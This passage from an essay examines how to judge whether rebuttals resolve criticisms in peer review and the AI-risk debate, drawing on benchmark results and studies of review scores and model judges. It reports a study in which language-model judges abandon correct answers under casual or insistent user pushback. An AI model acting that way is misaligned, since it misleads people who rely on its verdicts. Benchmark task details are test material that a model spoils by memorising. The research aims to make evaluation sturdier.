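The rule lets the reference answer overrule an expert who had read the paper. The reviewer may have decided that the recordings weren't needed after all, in which case the third concern is closer to withdrawn than unresolved. Someone tracking objections could avoid the problem by recording separately that the authors never supplied the recordings and that the reviewer stopped asking for them. The task's instructions also give the model a hint by warning that a correct judgement often means overriding a satisfied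 reviewer.

### What a score of 65.9 means

Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 out of 100 on the harder version of Rebuttal Bench and 83.1 on the easier one. An AI agent built both versions, which have ten tasks each. For the easier version, a person told the agent in one sentence what to build. For the harder one, a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material. The agent revised each version over ten rounds. The final version came from the round where the agent's own model scored lowest, among rounds whose tasks passed five quality checks.

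These scores measure more than whether Opus 5 labelled the concerns correctly. In the red nucleus task, a model grader awards up to 8.5 points under seven criteria, and only 2 of those points are directly for giving concerns the right status. Other points are for listing the concerns, quoting the rebuttal accurately and describing the experiment that would close each gap. So we can't conclude from the scores that Opus 5 misjudges a third of all rebuttals.

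A bigger problem is that the reference answers came from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which also built the tasks, attempted them, graded the attempts and carried out the quality checks. A task could go ahead only if Muse Spark's solution scored at least 90% against its own reference answer. Passing this check shows that the task is solvable and consistent, but the reference answer could still be wrong. Opus 5 may have lost some points by reasonably disagreeing with Muse Spark, and labels from independent experts would show how many.

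Luck could also explain part of the gap between the two versions, because there were ten tasks with one attempt at each. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because an Nvidia model that wasn't used in the construction fell even further, from 81 to 39.1.

The quality checks did catch a serious fault in one draft. The evidence files contained notes on which of the requested comparisons were missing. These notes gave away the answers, and the models scored close to 100%. People who summarise a debate for a judge can easily give away the answer in the same way, for example by writing "the reply never gives the figure the critic asked for".

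### Why a changed score is a poor measure

Reviewers at many conferences give papers a numerical score, and a rise in that score can suggest, but does not prove, that a rebuttal resolved a criticism. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) studied how scores change at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The conference's website shows only final scores, but they had saved the earlier ones. Their data cover about 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025.

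In 2024, 81% of review scores stayed the same after the rebuttal, 17% rose and about 1% fell. In 2025, 75% stayed the same, 23% rose and about 1% fell.

To see which replies went with higher scores, Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o label the exchanges for a sample of 4,000 papers. The model marked each weakness or question the authors hadn't answered as "Not Answered" and left the other fields blank. For the rest, it recorded whether the authors agreed with the point and how they responded, for example with new experiments, a vague promise or a bare "we agree".

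This scheme uses "evasion" for both a stance, playing down the importance of the reviewer's point, and a strategy, not addressing the point directly. Only the strategy is always a deflection, because authors who call a weakness unimportant may be right and may explain why.

The reviewer's initial score was the strongest predictor of a change, with low scores tending to rise and high ones to fall. The next strongest were the average score from the paper's other reviewers and then how much the reviewer took part in the discussion. The content of the reply mattered less. Vague defences had a weight of 0.19 and clarifications backed by evidence had 0.15, compared with 0.67 for the initial score and 0.37 for the other reviewers' average. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores and vague defences with unchanged ones, but these are correlations, and the weights for the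 types of reply are imprecise.

A score is a poor guide to individual criticisms, partly because it covers the whole review. Suppose a reviewer lists five weaknesses and the authors deal with three, misunderstand one and ignore one. If the score rises from 5 to 6, the new score doesn't show which criticisms the authors resolved. The scale is also coarse. ICLR didn't offer a 7, so a reviewer who started at 6 and wanted to raise the score after good replies would have had to go straight to 8.

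Reviewers also respond to one another. After the rebuttals, the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9% to 10%. Many reviewers changed their scores, usually upwards, within an hour of the reviews becoming visible, when the authors had barely had time to reply.

A review score may stay the same because the authors or the reviewer took no part in the discussion. Among the 2025 reviews with unchanged scores, the authors did not take part in 34% of cases, and the reviewer did not take part in 61%. Counting every unchanged score as a failed rebuttal would therefore include many cases where the authors wrote no rebuttal and others where the reviewer never responded to one.

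Like review scores, estimates of the probability of catastrophe can change for reasons unrelated to a rebuttal. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, some participants lowered their estimates because of recent news.

### Counting later silence as acceptance

In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked individual criticisms instead of scores. They gave a language model the full correspondence for 8,000 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2017 and 2024. The model split the reviews into single comments, found the authors' reply to each, and checked whether the reviewer raised the issue again in a later round. If the reviewer did not, the reply counted as a "persuasion success".

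Under this rule, the red nucleus paper's rebuttal resolved all three concerns, since the reviewer had no further questions. Under Rebuttal Bench, it resolved none. The two verdicts on the same correspondence differ because the first is based on what the reviewer did next and the second on what the authors supplied.

A journal reviewer's silence after a reply is better evidence that the criticism was resolved than a blog critic's silence. The blog critic may never have seen the reply, while the reviewer is usually sent it, asked to comment, and able to delay publication by objecting again. But a reviewer may also drop a point because the authors promised to do the work in future, or because it was never worth a second round. If a reviewer first raises an issue in the final round, there is no later round in which to repeat it. Jiang and colleagues also studied only papers that the journal eventually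 published, so their sample excludes papers rejected because the replies were inadequate.

The researchers call the measure a proxy and don't claim it reveals what reviewers thought. They checked things like the strength of a criticism and the work it caused against other models and human experts, but they didn't check persuasion success.

The rule may partly measure how easy a request was to meet. The success rate was highest when reviewers suggested references or complained about presentation, and authors argued back most often when reviewers questioned whether the paper contributed anything new. A tracker who applied the rule to the AI debate would probably find a high success rate for requests to correct a date or fix a broken link.

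### Single points and exact passages

To judge a reply, a reader has to know which criticism it answers. A paragraph in a review often contains several criticisms, and authors can answer only the easiest. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, broke reviews from three conferences into single weaknesses and used software to find the passage of the rebuttal that addressed each one. This gave them about 40,000 pairs of weaknesses and replies from 15,819 papers.

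The evaluation compared a sample of the software's links with passages that people had marked, and counted a link as correct if the two passages overlapped enough. By that standard, 95% of the links were correct, and the software found 93% of the passages it should have found.

A correctly linked reply may still be a bad one. For a smaller, cleaner collection, Ma and colleagues had two people read each of 2,000 pairs. The readers checked whether the passage addressed the concern directly and with substance, whether it contained a concrete action, and whether any later discussion still supported it. The final collection contains only 1,000 of the pairs.

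Linking criticisms to replies would have helped with the LeCun and Yampolskiy interviews, where the chains that the models compared lacked relevant replies. But the software searched a single rebuttal written to answer one set of reviews, and replies about AI risk are far more scattered.

### Saying in advance what would resolve a criticism

The red nucleus dispute would be easier to judge if the reviewer had written, "I will consider this resolved if a tracer from the spinal cord reaches these cells." Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, build a statement of this kind into EquiReview-R, a system that checks and revises AI-written reviews. The system compares criticisms with the paper under review and doesn't deal with rebuttals, but its record-keeping method would also work for rebuttals.

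For each criticism, EquiReview-R records the alleged fault, where it is in the paper, the best evidence on each side, and what would settle the matter (the resolution condition). Suppose a reviewer alleges that the researchers used their test data to choose between models. A statement that they kept the test data separate doesn't settle this, because they could have kept it in a separate file and still looked at it. The system has to check how they chose the model and whether they consulted the test labels.

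Stating what would resolve a criticism also distinguishes it from others that sound similar. For example, "One step in the theorem's proof is unjustified" and "The theorem doesn't establish how fast the method converges" both criticize the same theorem, but justifying the step would resolve only the first criticism.

The system then gives the criticism one of seven outcomes: supported, narrowed, refuted, merged with another, resolved, unresolved and serious, or unresolved and less serious. Refuted, merged and resolved criticisms no longer appear in the review that people read, but they stay in a permanent history, where anyone who doubts a refutation can check it.

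Zhang and colleagues compared EquiReview-R with a system that concentrates on finding weaknesses, using 271 papers. The share of reviews that kept a serious criticism they should have dropped or narrowed was 15.5% for the other system and 8.1% for EquiReview-R. When the other system used about as much computation as EquiReview-R to look for more weaknesses, its share was 17.3%. EquiReview-R missed no more serious problems than the other system, so the improvement didn't come from criticizing less. However, three OpenAI models judged the reviews, and human experts might have disagreed with them about which criticisms should have been kept.

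### Requiring a quotation

Model judges can also invent support for their verdicts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, where they used the model Grok 4.5 to check reviewers' criticisms of 101 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A verdict of "refuted" required a quotation of at least eight consecutive words from the criticized paper. A program then searched that paper for the quotation and downgraded the verdict if the words weren't there.

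One reviewer was surprised to see no mention of a paper by de Haan and colleagues on imitation learning. The model quoted a sentence that named the paper and described its subject. The model could uphold a complaint that something was missing only if it listed at least three terms it had searched for.

Liu and colleagues tested the checker with 25 sentences from real papers. They turned each sentence into a complaint that the paper had omitted that point, then had the checker assess the complaint against the source paper and against an unrelated one. The checker was right 48 times out of 50.

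The method can record a valid criticism as refuted, because the model read the final versions of the papers. The versions that the reviewers had seen weren't available. In about 89% of the refuted criticisms, the reviewer said that something was missing, and the authors may have added it in response. The sentence about de Haan could be one of those additions. If so, the reviewer was right and the authors fixed the problem. A tracker can avoid this error by saving a dated copy of the text when someone raises an objection.

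A quotation shows only that the words appear in the source. Someone still has to judge whether they answer the criticism, because an author can mention a problem without dealing with it. The checker's instructions partly account for this by requiring it to mark a bad explanation as partial.

Liu and colleagues used these verdicts to test whether correct criticisms had more influence. Each group of reviewers reported to an area chair, who wrote a note explaining the decision. Of the issues raised by one reviewer, 5.7% appeared in the note, compared with 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Whether an issue was correct made no detectable difference to whether it appeared. Criticisms that a second, independent group of reviewers also made were no more likely to be correct. An objection that many people repeat is therefore more likely to get attention, but a tracker shouldn't count the repetition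 as evidence that the objection is sound.

### Model judges and insistent rebuttals

A model judge may also change its verdict because someone tells it to. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight language models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as logic and medicine, then challenged each model with a conflicting answer from another model. In some cases, the conflicting answer came in a follow-up message from a user. In others, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the better one.

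The models accepted the rival answer more often when a user gave it as a follow-up. Detailed reasoning also made them easier to persuade, even when it led to a wrong answer. Casual remarks such as "The answer should be C", which gives no reason, swayed them more than formal critiques did.

The models in the study included GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. But multiple-choice questions have a right answer that a model can stick to. Whether a rebuttal resolves a criticism is often a matter of degree, which probably makes a judge easier to persuade.

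These results suggest how to handle appeals. If a model marks a reply as deflected and the author insists in the same conversation that it was a complete answer, the model may give in. A fairer procedure would add any new reasons from the author to the reply, then show the objection and reply side by side, without names, to a fresh judge. Whoever runs the record could also test the judge first with two versions of an irrelevant reply, one in two plain sentences and the other a page of confident detail. If the longer version gets a better status, the judge is rewarding length or confidence.

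### Objections that ask for no experiment

Some objections in the AI debate are specific, like a reviewer's complaint. If a critic says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never explains how natural selection differs from training a neural network, a defender can quote the passage that does. The AI 2027 forecasters likewise corrected specific faults, such as a bug in the code, but the broader objections remained in dispute.

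The check of NeurIPS reviews found a similar split.

| Kind of criticism | Upheld | Refuted | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete: the paper itself can settle it | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Conceptual: a judgement, such as "the techniques look incremental" | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| Outside the paper: only other work or the world can settle it | 24% | 9% | 67% |

The checker could uphold only complaints that something was missing, so it was bound to handle judgements poorly. Anyone who checks texts for quotations will face the same limit with many of the main objections about AI risk, because those objections are conceptual or depend on the future.

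When a criticism makes a prediction, the critic can say what result would settle it. A critic who says that today's models are becoming safer could name a set of tests, a failure rate and a date, and agree to withdraw the objection if the models fail more often than that. The critic has to set these terms before the results are known, or each side will choose the tests that suit it.

It is harder to write a condition for resolving the sceptics' complaint that arguments with many steps are usually wrong, because no experiment would settle it. The sceptics could still say what kind of reply would help, perhaps a version of the argument with fewer steps, or a reason to think this argument is more reliable than the failed ones it resembles. Readers may disagree about whether a reply meets such a condition, but they will be judging it by the same standard.

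Rebuttal Bench's labels would be unfair to many replies of this kind. Its definition of "resolved" requires a new experiment, a reanalysis, a citation or a change to the text. The reply that the shutdown argument depends only on goals, not evolved drives, contains no new evidence. A strict judge might therefore mark the objection unresolved or even deflected, although the critic hadn't asked for evidence.

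The AI debate also needs a status for people who admit they can't supply what a critic wants. The red nucleus researchers said they couldn't make the recordings, and Rebuttal Bench has a separate label for this kind of admission so that judges don't confuse it with evasion. Nobody can test a safety method on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and a researcher who says so leaves the objection open without dodging it.

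Critics can abuse resolution conditions too, for example by demanding proof that no AI will ever harm anyone. One of the quality checks on Rebuttal Bench rejects tasks with impossible requirements, and it ruled out one of the hardest drafts. Someone keeping a record of the AI debate could apply a similar check by asking the critic to describe a reply that would meet the condition. If the critic can't think of one, the objection may still belong in the record, but the lack of an answer shouldn't count against the other side.
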